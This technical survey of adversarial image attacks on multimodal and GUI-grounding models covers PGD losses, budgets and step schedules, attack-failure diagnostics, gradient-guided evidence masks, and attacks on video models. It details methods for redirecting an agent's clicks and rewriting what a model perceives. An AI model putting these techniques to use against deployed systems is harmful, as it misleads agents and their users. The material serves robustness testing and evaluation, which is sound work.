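The attack raises the squared distance between the expected click and the centre of the correct button or field. They compared this loss with others on two models, OS-Atlas and UGround, using only tasks that the model got right on the clean screenshot. The budget was 16/255, with 100 steps of 1/255, and an attack succeeded if the click landed outside the correct element:

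| Loss raised | OS-Atlas | UGround |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the correct coordinates | 37.9% | 27.1% |
| Digits only, equal weights | 43.9% | 27.0% |
| Digits weighted by place value | 62.7% | 53.9% |
| Distance between vision features | 58.5% | 42.2% |
| Distance of the expected click | 75.1% | 72.9% |

As Gao and colleagues found, the feature attack is more effective than the plain text loss, but a loss that measures the error properly is more effective still. Changing only the loss takes UGround from appearing fairly stable to getting nearly three-quarters of the tasks wrong, which is a good reason not to judge a model by a single loss.

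The best loss also depends on the aim. Ran and Zhao first tried to send the click to a particular place by minimising the distance between the expected click and the target, but this succeeded only 16% of the time on OS-Atlas and 28% on UGround. This loss can fail because the expected digit can match the target even when the most likely digit, which the model writes, does not. In their example, the model gives probability 0.48 to the digit 1, 0.16 to 8 and 0.36 to 9. The expected value is 5, the target, but the model writes 1. Raising the probability of each target digit directly, with more weight on the hundreds than on the units, increased success to 45% on OS-Atlas and 63% on UGround.

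### Budget, steps and restarts

The budget has to be too small to change the correct answer. Suppose the red channel is about 0.55 in the green banana's peel and would be 0.85 in a yellow one's. A budget of 0.30 (77/255) would let the search turn the banana yellow, and "yellow" would then be the correct answer. Attacks on multimodal models commonly use budgets between 1/255 and 16/255. Zini and colleagues went up to 0.20 (51/255), which is hard to reconcile with their description of the changes as imperceptible. The budget should be smaller for fine print or a pale tint than for a large, plainly coloured object.

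Small budgets are often enough for an attack to succeed. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2023) describes attacks on OpenFlamingo, an early open model, at 1/255 and 4/255. Even with only the largest 60% of the pixel changes kept, the model's score on a standard measure of caption quality fell to 25 at the smaller budget and below 4 at the larger. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores near zero on captions and questions for models with the standard version of CLIP, a widely used encoder trained on images and their captions. An unprotected model can therefore be expected to answer wrongly at a moderate budget. Repeating the attack at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16/255 is more informative than testing a single budget because it shows roughly how large a change each answer can withstand. In a subset of Ran and Zhao's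 tasks, the click attack on OS-Atlas succeeded 55% of the time at 4/255 and 76% at 16/255.

The step size and the number of steps have to suit the budget. A pixel must change by $2\varepsilon$ to cross the allowed range, so the number of steps multiplied by the step size should comfortably exceed that. One hundred steps of 1/255 can cover 100/255, about three times the width of a range of ±16/255. Ten steps can't cross that range, and after ten, Ran and Zhao's attack on UGround had reached 42%, compared with its final 73%. Carlini and colleagues suggest that white-box attacks (those that use the model's weights) on ordinary photographs usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of 1/255 at a budget of 8/255, though some models need far more. On OpenFlamingo, increasing the steps from 500 to 5,000 still strengthened the attack.

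With a fixed step size, large steps explore quickly but overshoot near a maximum, while small steps can keep the whole run within a small region of the allowed changes. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD adjusts the step size during the run. It begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks progress at set points, which for a run of 100 steps are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size wasn't halved then. After each halving, it resumes from the best image so far. On the 43 classifiers, it lowered average accuracy by one to two points more than the best fixed-step version of PGD. This gain is smaller than the one from changing the loss, but testers don't have to tune the step size for each model.

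Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard set, are Auto-PGD with different losses. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and the fourth uses no gradients. On all but two of more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack produced lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. It requires a fixed list of classes, so it is easiest to apply to multiple-choice questions. Croce and Hein's rescaled margin loss needs at least three options, so it can't be used on yes-or-no questions.

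Restarting from several random points guards against an unlucky start. Carlini and colleagues advise doing it at least once to see whether the result changes, and mention ten starting points as effective. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of several images from two small image datasets, and the final losses were very similar. The perturbations, however, were about as far apart as randomly chosen points in the budget, and nearly at right angles to one another. If multimodal models behave the same way, a tester can trust the size of the loss increase much more than the pattern of any single perturbation, and it would be a mistake to read that pattern as showing which pixels the model relies on.

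### Attacking the model as it really runs

Before an image reaches the vision encoder, software resizes it, subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. Standard image libraries do this without tracking gradients, so a tester has to rewrite these operations in differentiable form and check that the new version produces the same output as the original on clean images. Including resizing in the gradient calculation steers the search toward patterns that remain after resizing. Otherwise, much of a fine-grained perturbation cancels out when, for example, halving the image's width and height averages each block of four pixels.

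The limit on pixel changes should apply to ordinary pixel values, before normalisation. A limit of 8/255 applied after normalisation, with a typical standard deviation of 0.27, allows ordinary pixel values to change by only about 2/255, so the model will seem more robust than it is.

Resolution also affects the result. Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, found that a feature attack removed 41% of UGround's correct clicks at high resolution and 71% at low resolution. The linear argument alone predicts the opposite, because a larger image has more pixels to perturb. But UGround was also less accurate on clean images at low resolution (70%, against 87% at high resolution), so many of its correct clicks there were probably already close to failing. Testers should run the attack at the resolution they want to draw conclusions about.

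Some steps have no useful gradient. JPEG compression rounds its numbers, for example, and the gradient of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy, as Tramèr and colleagues describe it, is to perform the real operation on the way forward and treat it as if it had changed nothing on the way back. For a step that varies at random, such as a random crop, they average the gradient over several draws $T_1, \dots, T_n$ of the transformation:

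$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(T_k(x)\big).$$

Each step then takes $n$ times as much computation. Averaging is also useful when the model is deterministic but the tester wants a perturbation that doesn't depend on exact pixel alignment. Ran and Zhao's perturbations did depend on such details. Their search had not allowed for JPEG compression or blur, and a single round of either cut the success of their click attack from about 75% to between 13% and 21%.

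Finally, the search works with real numbers, but an ordinary image file stores whole steps of 1/255. Saving the result rounds a change of 0.4/255 to nothing and one of 0.6/255 to a full step. At a budget of 16/255 this hardly matters, but at 1/255 it can undo or distort much of the perturbation. If the original came from an 8-bit file and the budget is a whole number of steps, rounding never pushes a change over the budget. The tester should save the image in a lossless format such as PNG, load it again and report the model's answer to the reloaded image.

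### What "adaptive" means

A diagnostic perturbation is adaptive if the tester recomputes it for each input and the current model. Reusing a fixed set of perturbed images saves computation but weakens the test. For example, images that Ran and Zhao optimised against OS-Atlas misled UGround on only 17% of tasks, and images optimised against UGround misled OS-Atlas on 39%.

In security research, an adaptive attack is one designed to defeat a known defence. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had come with adaptive evaluations, and defeated all of them. They concluded that no automatic procedure can replace studying the particular defence. By this standard, running PGD afresh on every image is not adaptive if the attacker has ignored how the defence works. The term's ambiguity has caused confusion. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*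 (2024), a critique of a defence called Sabre, records a reply in which Sabre's developers say they took the term to mean choosing the most suitable attack for each sample, whereas the critique meant an attack built against Sabre. Auto-PGD's step size is "adaptive" in a third sense, since it responds only to the progress of the search.

An ordinary open-weight model being tested for visual grounding usually has no defence against attacks. The security sense becomes relevant if the model includes a filter that cleans up images, or if its developers trained it on perturbed inputs. In those cases, a failed attack may show only that the attack did not suit the model.

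### Signs that the search has failed

An attack that leaves the answer unchanged is only informative if the search worked. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned six common failures into automatic checks, and Carlini and colleagues give a longer list of tests to run by hand. The most useful ones for a multimodal model are these:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
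|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or not a number | A preprocessing step blocks it, or the model's confidence has rounded to 1 | Differentiable preprocessing, 32-bit loss, margin |
| Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more | Randomness in the model, or noisy gradients | Average the gradient over several draws |
| The loss is still rising at the end | Too few steps, or steps too small | Double the number of steps |
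| The loss jumps about or stops rising early at a low value | Steps too large, or a flat region | Smaller steps, new starting points, another loss |
| One step does more damage than many | An error in the loop, or steps too large | Plot the loss at every step |
| A larger budget does less damage | The search has not converged | More steps, adjusted step size |
| Random noise or a gradient-free method succeeds where PGD fails | Misleading gradients | Inspect those images, change the loss |
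| The attack works in the tester's code but not in the normal pipeline | Different preprocessing | Match the two and repeat |

Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last image of a run, even when an earlier one was more damaging. A run could therefore find an image that caused a wrong answer at step 60, lose it by step 100 and be counted as a failure. Returning the most damaging image from the whole run fixes this.

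A loss that levels off is harder to interpret, because this can happen both when the search has succeeded and when it has stopped too low. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss level off within a few steps, but Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size levels off below the values that Auto-PGD reaches, whatever step size they chose. If doubling the number of steps, changing the step size and restarting all lead to about the same loss, the plateau is probably close to the highest loss that a gradient-based search can find.

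An image classifier with a zero gradient almost certainly has a technical fault, but a multimodal model that answers from the text alone would also have a zero gradient. Replacing the image with a blank one can tell these cases apart. If this changes the probability of "green" a great deal, the answer depends on the pixels, and the zero gradient must come from saturation or a fault in the code.

The other check is to remove the budget. Carlini and colleagues expect any working attack on a classifier to succeed every time then, because the search could in principle turn the picture into one of something else. But even a working attack fails on a model that ignores the image. Testers should therefore debug their attack on questions with high image information gain, where they know a different picture changes the answer, before running it on the rest.

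## Removing evidence with gradient-guided masks

A perturbation of 8/255 that changes the model's answer from "green" to "yellow" leaves the peel plainly visible to a person, so the error shows little about how the model would answer without the peel. An evidence mask tests this more directly by removing the regions the answer depends on most.

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested gradient-guided masks and FGSM on the same questions, which they had selected for high scaled image information gain. The model answered 88.3% correctly on clean images, 66.3% when a mask blacked out half of each image, and 35.3% under FGSM. FGSM lowered accuracy by 53 points, compared with 22 for the mask, even though it removed nothing from the images, so the drop it causes is a poor measure of how much the model needs the evidence. Accuracy on the masked images was also surprisingly high, given that half of each image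 was missing. The model may have guessed some answers from the text, and some masks may have missed the evidence or left a second source of it visible.

The two main ways to find the regions to remove are to optimise the mask over hundreds of steps and to rank image patches by gradient after a single backward pass.

### Learning a mask by optimisation

In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) gave each pixel $u$ a number $m(u)$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with a fill $b(u)$, such as a constant colour or random noise:

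$$x_m(u) = m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,b(u).$$

(With blur as the fill, $m(u)$ controls the width of the blur instead.) They worked with image classifiers, but putting the probability of the answer in place of the class score gives an objective for a multimodal model:

$$\min_m\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[p(y \mid x^{\tau}_m, q)\big] + \lambda_1 \sum_u \big(1-m(u)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta.$$

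The first term is the probability of the answer after masking, averaged over small random shifts $\tau$ of the image relative to the mask. The second penalizes the area removed, and the third penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values. Gradient descent then adjusts $m$.

Fong and Vedaldi used 300 steps and a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, which they enlarged to the size of the image. They set $\lambda_1$ to 0.0001, so, ignoring roughness, deleting another cell is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than 0.0001. The penalty for deleting all 784 cells is about 0.08.

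The shifts and the roughness penalty prevent the mask from becoming an adversarial perturbation. When these constraints were too weak, one mask formed swirls along the rim of a cup. Another, meant to delete a pole, added sharp-edged shapes to the sky. Both stopped the classifier from recognising the object while leaving it visible. Blur is less prone to this than a constant colour or noise, because it can't easily create sharp contrasts.

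As a check, Fong and Vedaldi simplified their masks to on-or-off shapes and applied them to 5,000 images with all three fills. The class scores fell quickly with each fill, which suggests the masks covered regions that mattered to the classifier. A mask that works only with its original fill and exact soft edges probably depends on an artefact.

A good mask locates the part of an image that the model relies on, which may not be the evidence for the correct answer. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the learned mask picked out a spoon, and blurring the spoon lowered the class score more than blurring the jar of sauce did. A tester who wants to know whether the model uses the right evidence therefore has to compare the mask with the actual position of that evidence in the image.

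The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are hard to choose, because probability, area and roughness have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fixed the area instead. They considered only masks from a smooth family $\mathcal{M}$ and looked for the one that keeps a share $a$ of the image's $N$ pixels and gives the highest score $f$:

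$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \sum_u m(u) = aN} f(x_m).$$

To kethe mask at the chosen area, the method sorts the mask's values and penalises their squared distance from a list with the right number of zeros and ones. For five pixels and an area of 40%, the target is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). A mask with sorted values (0, 0, 0.2, 0.7, 1) has a penalty of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. The penalty's weight is so large that the weight's exact value hardly affects the result.

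Repeating the search at several areas gives the smallest region that is sufficient on its own:

$$a^* = \min\{a : f(x_{m_a}) \ge f_0\},$$

where $f_0$ is the score on the unaltered image. In one picture of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image. Up to $a^*$, larger regions scored at least as high as smaller ones for 98.45% of the images tested. The method is slow, as six areas at 1,600 steps each take 9,600 gradient computations per image.

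This version keeps a region and blurs the rest. To remove evidence, the tester instead searches for the region of a given area whose removal lowers the score most. The two searches can give different regions if the image contains the evidence twice, because keeping either copy is enough to preserve the score, while lowering it requires removing both.

Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, adapted learned masks to models that answer in sentences. They optimize a single mask so that removing the selected region makes the answer unlikely and showing only that region makes it likely. They score only the tokens whose log-probability is much higher with the real image than with a fully blurred one, and they exclude the first token because it mostly sets the structure of the sentence.

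On one set of questions for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the optimised masks had a deletion score of 0.37 (lower is better), against 0.68 for Grad-CAM, a standard gradient heat map. The insertion scores (higher is better) were 0.81 for the masks and 0.44 for Grad-CAM. Some advantage is expected, since the masks were optimised for deletion and insertion and the heat map wasn't. The masks were often scattered over several regions, which makes the optimisation harder and suggests that answers often depend on more than one part of the image.

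### Ranking patches by gradient

Liu, Chen and colleagues use a much quicker method in EVAN, their system for training models on answers given without the evidence. They start from a verified correct answer and differentiate its scaled image information gain with respect to every pixel of the image. They then divide the image into patches $P_r$ of 16 by 16 pixels and add up the absolute gradients in each:

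$$a_r = \sum_{u \in P_r} \left| \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{scaled\ IIG}}{\partial x(u)} \right|.$$

The mask blacks out the highest-scoring half of the patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 196 such patches, so the mask covers 98.

The scaling turns out not to affect the mask. With $\ell$ again standing for the mean log-probability per token, the blank-image terms don't depend on $x$, and the derivative is

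$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{scaled\ IIG}}{\partial x(u)} = \frac{1}{-\ell(x_\varnothing)+\eta}\,\frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial x(u)}.$$

The fraction in front is the same positive number for every pixel, so the patches have the same order as with the gradient of $\ell(x)$ alone. For a fixed answer, FGSM uses the same gradient up to a constant factor, but it takes the sign of each entry, whereas the mask takes the size.

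Absolute values matter because positive and negative gradients would otherwise cancel. A colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 values. If half have a gradient of 0.002 and half have a gradient of −0.002, the gradients sum to zero, but their absolute values sum to about 1.5.

Suppose a picture of the green banana has only nine patches, with these invented scores:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
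| Top | 0.3 (kettle) | 0.9 (wall) | 0.2 (wall) |
| Middle | 1.1 (tabletop) | 4.0 (peel) | 2.6 (peel) |
| Bottom | 0.4 (tabletop) | 0.7 (tabletop) | 1.5 (dark shadow) |

Half of nine patches is 4.5, which rounds down to four. The four highest scores are 4.0, 2.6, 1.5 and 1.1, so the mask blacks out both patches of peel, the shadow and one patch of tabletop. The tester then runs the model on the masked picture and records the new probability of "green".

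The shadow illustrates a weakness of the method. A large gradient means the answer is sensitive to small changes in the patch, but blacking out pixels that are already nearly black barely changes the image. To first order, setting a patch to zero changes the log-probability by $-\sum_u x(u)\,\partial \ell/\partial x(u)$, which depends on the pixel values as well as the gradient. Fong and Vedaldi derived the same product of gradient and pixel value for classifiers. This is still only a linear estimate of the effect of a large edit, so a high patch score can't replace measuring the mask's effect.

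Masks can also cover empty background. In a genetics question whose image had large blank areas, Liu, Chen and colleagues' mask covered some of the blank space as well as the genotype needed for the answer. They suggest this happens because vision transformers use the tokens of uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. If so, a tester can't assume that every high-scoring patch contains evidence the model used.

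In another case, the question was how long a train stops at Burlington. The timetable listed arrival at 12:55 P.M. and departure at 1:10 P.M., so the answer was 15 minutes. The mask hid the arrival time and all but the end of the departure time. A 3-billion-parameter model then gave a departure time of 10:00 P.M. and an arrival time of 11:00 P.M., and answered that the train stopped for an hour. Its answer had depended on the hidden entries, but it made up replacements instead of reporting that it couldn't read them.

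Making the masks takes fairly little compute. Liu, Chen and colleagues needed 1.98 hours on four H200 GPUs for 7,774 images, or about 3.7 GPU-seconds per image. But the method requires a known correct answer. Gröpl, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gradient Grounding*, avoid this requirement by differentiating the model's uncertainty about its next token, measured as entropy, with respect to the visual tokens. They use the resulting map to find regions to enlarge and show to the model again.

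Their results are some of the better evidence that gradients can locate the useful parts of an image in multimodal models. On V*, a benchmark that requires finding small details in crowded images, the extra close-ups raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 73.3% to 86.9%. Close-ups alone don't seem to explain such gains, because with LLaVA-1.5, those chosen from attention maps raised accuracy on V* by less than two points, while those chosen by the entropy gradient raised it by ten. Gröpl and colleagues also found that weaker models' maps more often highlighted the wrong place, so a mask for a weak model is more likely to miss the evidence.

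### Mask size and redundant evidence

Liu, Chen and colleagues masked half of each image because that share worked best in training, but that is not a reason to use it for diagnosis. If the banana covers 20 of 196 patches, a mask of 98 patches must remove at least 78 others, which may include the table, the bowl and the kitchen. A drop in the probability of "green" could then come from losing the setting. Masking the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of patches in turn shows how much must be removed before the answer changes.

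The shape of the mask matters as well as its area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each bird photograph in a dataset and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy was 71% when the deleted pixels were scattered individually and 28% when they formed one solid rectangle. Neighbouring pixels are so similar that scattered gaps remove little information. Masking whole patches therefore removes evidence better than masking individual pixels.

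Redundant evidence is harder to deal with. Suppose the kettle in the nine-patch picture reflects the banana, and the model can read the colour from either place. Let $s$ and $t$ be the visible shares of the peel and the reflection, and let the probability of "green" be

$$p = 1-(1-s)(1-t).$$

When both sources are fully visible, $p$ is 1. The derivative with respect to $s$ is $1-t$, so it is zero, as is the derivative with respect to $t$. Removing either source alone leaves $p$ at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. A gradient ranking would miss both sources, and so would a test that covers one region at a time.

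Real models are rarely this symmetrical, and recomputing the gradient after each removal often helps. In the nine-patch picture, suppose the one-pass mask of four patches lowers the probability of "green" only from 0.90 to 0.70, because the reflection in the kettle is still visible. The tester could instead black out the two patches of peel first and then compute new scores. The kettle might now score 3.2 instead of 0.3, since the model now depends on it. Blacking out the kettle and the next-highest patch again makes four patches in total, but the probability might fall to 0.06. With only the one-pass mask, the tester could have concluded that the model barely used the banana's colour.

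When masking is repeated, each new gradient comes from a more damaged image, so later passes may find whatever region still lowers the probability. Gröpl and colleagues stop their repeated close-ups when the highlighted area becomes more scattered. For masking, it is simpler to record the probability after every pass and note which region caused each large drop.

A learned deletion mask can handle redundant evidence if it starts with enough of the image hidden. If it started with the whole image visible, it would face the same zero gradients. Fong and Vedaldi began with a central disc large enough to remove nearly all of the class score, and let the optimisation reduce it. Uncovering either source of evidence then raises the score, so both affect the gradient.

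### What to put in the hole

An image can't have gaps, so removed pixels must be replaced with something, and the replacement carries its own information. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random patches in photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Its predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which are reasonable descriptions of a grid of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was blacked out, the model's wrong answers were mostly unrelated to the original content.

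The shape of a mask can also reveal what it hides, though coarse square patches reveal less than tight outlines. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on only the black-and-white masks for a set of small images. It identified the object correctly almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images. Similarly, a tight black silhouette of a banana would remove the peel but keep the outline, which is a spurious cue for "yellow".

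The best fill depends on the question. For the colour of the banana, the main options compare as follows:

| Fill | What the model receives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black | A dark block | It answers "black" or describes the block |
| Blur | A green smear | The colour is still there |
| Interpolation from nearby pixels | Roughly the colour of the tabletop | Any peel left at the edge spreads green into the hole |
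| Generated content (inpainting) | A realistic scene | The generator paints in a yellow banana |
| Content from another image | A bare tabletop, or a different banana | Visible seams, or a new correct answer |

Blur removes small print and fine detail well but colour poorly. Inpainting gives the most natural pictures, but the generator has also learned from ordinary photographs and may fill in the typical object that the test was meant to rule out, so someone has to check its output. Deliberately pasting in a yellow banana makes "yellow" the correct answer, so the test then measures whether the model follows new evidence.

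With a vision transformer, the tester can drop the tokens of the hidden patches instead of filling those patches in. Jain, Salman and colleagues found that such a network mostly kept its original prediction when they removed large parts of the image this way, and that its errors stayed related to the image's content. In a multimodal model, the tester must drop the tokens before the encoder processes them, because afterwards the remaining tokens contain information from the dropped ones. The remaining patches must keep their original positions, and models that merge neighbouring patches need whole groups dropped together.

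Some responses will describe the edit, whatever is used to fill the masked region. Liu, Chen and colleagues filtered out responses to which the model assigned too low a probability given the clean image. Of 100 filtered-out responses that they checked, 30 were garbled and 10 described the mask. Discarding these makes sense when collecting plausible wrong answers for training. In a diagnostic test, though, "that part of the picture is covered" is a correct and informative response, and the tester should count it separately.

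### Lost information or an unnatural input

A model's accuracy can drop on masked images because the mask removed something the model needed, or because the model handles images with holes badly. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) separated these causes with a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They masked the training images in the same way as the test images and trained new networks from scratch, so that the networks were already familiar with holes when tested.

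ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour, the original network scored 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images scored 63.5%. Only about a sixth of the original drop remained after retraining, so most of the drop came from the images being unfamiliar to the network. The surviving pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

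Hooker and colleagues then used ROAR to compare ways of choosing which pixels to remove. Removing the pixels with the largest plain gradients reduced the retrained networks' accuracy no more than removing random pixels. Accuracy fell much more when pixels were chosen by the average of the squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of the image, or by the variance of the gradients over those copies.

This seems to be only indirect evidence against EVAN's patch scores, which come from a single gradient, because Hooker and colleagues ranked separate pixels. The two successful variants also tended to remove whole objects. Song, Cha and Seo showed that blurring an importance map improved its ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the model. Plain gradients may therefore fail partly because their masks are scattered, which patches avoid. Averaging squared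 gradients over noisy copies of the input before adding them up by patch is still a sensible precaution, though it takes 15 times as much computation as one gradient.

Retraining takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Most testers could not do this with a large multimodal model. Retraining also measures something slightly different from a grounding test. A retrained network may learn to use clues that the original ignored, so ROAR shows what information is left in the masked images rather than what one particular model uses.

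Rong and colleagues propose a faster procedure, ROAD, which skips the retraining and fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. On small images it took 33 seconds per method, against 65 minutes for ROAR. Its rankings of methods agreed closely with those from retraining on the same filled-in images, with correlations of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. With a constant fill, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.09. ROAD is still in use, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), but Song, Cha and Seo found that it favours blurred maps as strongly as ROAR does. It also compares methods over a whole dataset and can't guarantee the result for a single picture.

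Dropping tokens also avoids retraining. When Jain, Salman and colleagues retrained their vision transformer on images with missing patches, it behaved much as before, while the convolutional network changed a great deal. If a multimodal model's software makes dropping tokens awkward, the tester can apply the same mask with two or three different fills and check whether the answer changes each time.

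Masking the lowest-ranked patches instead of the highest is also a useful check. ResNet-50 often changed its prediction even when the least relevant regions were masked first, which suggested that the black squares themselves caused the change. If a multimodal model stops answering "green" as often when the mask covers the wall as when it covers the peel, there is a problem with the mask or the ranking, and the tester can't yet draw a conclusion about grounding.

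## Perturbing video and sound

A tester masking the evidence in a photograph chooses regions, and in a video must also choose moments. Most models discard the majority of a video's frames before any computation starts. Suppose the green banana appears in a five-second clip of someone lowering it into a bowl. A model can answer "What color is the banana?" from almost any frame, but it needs several frames in the right order to tell whether the person is putting the banana in or taking it out.

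### Attacking the frames the model receives

*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) lists what Qwen3-VL takes from clips of 150 frames, about five seconds each. The paper's attack tries to make the model describe a different video, with a perturbation budget of 2/255. The last column gives the share of 128 clips on which the attack met the paper's strict standard for success.

| Sampling rate | Frames used | Visual tokens | Success |
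|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per second | 4 (numbers 0, 50, 99 and 149) | 896 | 57.8% |
| 1 per second | The same 4 | 896 | 55.5% |
| 2 per second | 10 | 2,240 | 63.3% |
| 4 per second | 20 | 4,480 | 60.9% |

At the two lower rates, an edit to frame 75 never reaches the model, so the gradient for that frame is zero. A tester could black out 146 of the 150 frames without changing the answer. The tester should therefore run the model's own sampler first and compute the perturbation on the frames it returns. Passing the altered frames directly to the model is safest, because ordinary video files use lossy compression, which can damage a fine perturbation as JPEG does.

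In *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (AAAI 2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of perturbing frames other than those a model samples. An earlier attack, FMM, picks key frames by optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves, and perturbs a sparse set of pixels in them. With full access to the target model, it overturned between 15% and 28% of the correct answers that four video models gave about short clips. Perturbing every pixel of the frames each model samples raised this to between 52% and 69%. Because this second attack also changed more pixels, the choice of frames explains only part of the gain.

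Huang and colleagues' own attack doesn't require access to the target model's internals. It computes the perturbation on BLIP-2, an image model, and transfers it to video models. The method cuts the video into segments of about three frames and runs 50 PGD steps on the first frame of each, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The steps push the perturbed features away from the clean ones and from a caption that states the correct answer. The attack then copies each perturbation to the rest of its segment. It overturned 58.0% of correct answers on average, compared with 32.7% without the copying and 42.7% when the perturbation moved with the optical flow instead.

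A tester who has the model's weights knows which frames it samples, so copying a perturbation across frames is useful only if the same perturbed video has to work at several frame rates. A transferred perturbation is also a poor diagnostic because it is computed from another model's gradients.

The same results show that a success rate can be misleading on its own. FMM perturbations computed on VideoChat overturned 20.7% of Video-LLaMA's correct answers. Yet Video-LLaMA's accuracy rose slightly, from 53.8% to 54.1%, so about as many wrong answers must have become right. Many of those changes probably had little to do with the attack's aim. The transfer attack from BLIP-2 cut Video-LLaMA's accuracy to 17.1%, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

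### Pooling, repetition and memory

Some video models average features over time before the language model processes them. With $T$ frames, the average is

$$\bar f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x_t+\delta_t).$$

When a model averages features across 16 frames, perturbing one frame moves the average by only a sixteenth of the change in that frame's features. If the tester perturbs all 16 and their features move in the same direction, the average moves by the full amount. If they move in unrelated directions, it moves by only about a quarter of that ($1/\sqrt{16}$). PGD can find changes that add up if the gradient passes through the averaging step, but attacking each frame separately does nothing to align the changes.

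*VidDoS* (2026), which describes a denial-of-service attack on video models, treats sampling and pooling as a low-pass filter that dilutes faint noise spread over the picture. Its attack therefore uses a concentrated patch. A patch suits a single perturbation meant for every video, but dilution seems to matter less when the tester optimises for one clip. The attack in the table above worked about as well with 20 frames as with 4. Results at the two lowest rates differ by three clips out of 128 even though the frames are identical, so the other differences are not much larger than the variation between runs.

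Repetition across frames causes more trouble for masks. If a clear view of the peel in any single frame is enough, blacking it out in one frame has no effect, so the mask has to follow the banana through all the sampled frames. The banana's reflection in the kettle posed the same problem, but in video it is the normal case.

Video also needs far more memory, because backpropagation stores intermediate results for every visual token. Going from 4 frames to 20 multiplies the visual tokens by five and the pairs of visual tokens that attention compares by 25. If the encoder handles each frame separately, the tester can save memory by splitting the calculation. The encoder first turns each frame $x_t$ into tokens $v_t$ without storing anything else. Backpropagation through the language model then gives the gradient with respect to those tokens, and the tester takes it back through the encoder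 one frame at a time:

$$\nabla_{x_t} L = \left(\frac{\partial v_t}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{v_t} L.$$

This gives the exact gradient but requires running the encoder twice. If a model joins frames in pairs, as Qwen3-VL does, each pair has to stay together.

### Training a network to make the perturbation

*CAVALRY-V* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considered iterative methods such as PGD impractical for long videos. The researchers instead trained a generator, a network that takes in frames and outputs a perturbation within the budget in one pass. It can process a video of several minutes in seconds. Training it still required gradients through a multimodal model, and GPU memory limited them to the one-billion-parameter InternVL-2.5-1B.

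The generator learns to increase a weighted sum of three losses: the loss on the correct answer, the distance between clean and perturbed features in the model's vision encoder, and the same distance in an image classifier trained to resist perturbations, which should help the attack transfer. Zhang and colleagues trained the generator for 1.4 million steps on captioned images, then on questions about images, and finally on batches of frames from the same video.

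They tested it on seven other models at a budget of 16/255, using MMBench-Video, a benchmark of open-ended questions whose answers a language model grades. Average scores fell by between 6% (Aria, from 1.60 to 1.50) and 14% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 1.45 to 1.25). GPT-4.1 mini fell from 1.88 to 1.70. The paper's headline figure of 22.8% is how much larger the drops were than those from the best earlier attack.

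The paper includes a control with uniform random noise, but only for how well the perturbation follows the motion in the video. If $W(\delta_{t-1})$ is the previous frame's perturbation, shifted along the optical flow, the measure is

$$\mathrm{NFC} = 1-\frac{\lVert W(\delta_{t-1})-\delta_t\rVert_2}{\lVert\delta_t\rVert_2}.$$

A perturbation that moves exactly with the scene scores 1. The generator scored 0.84, while uniform noise scored −0.53, close to the −0.41 expected from unrelated noise of equal strength in each frame. The benchmark results don't include uniform noise, so they can't show how much of the damage came from the optimised pattern and how much from adding noise of that size.

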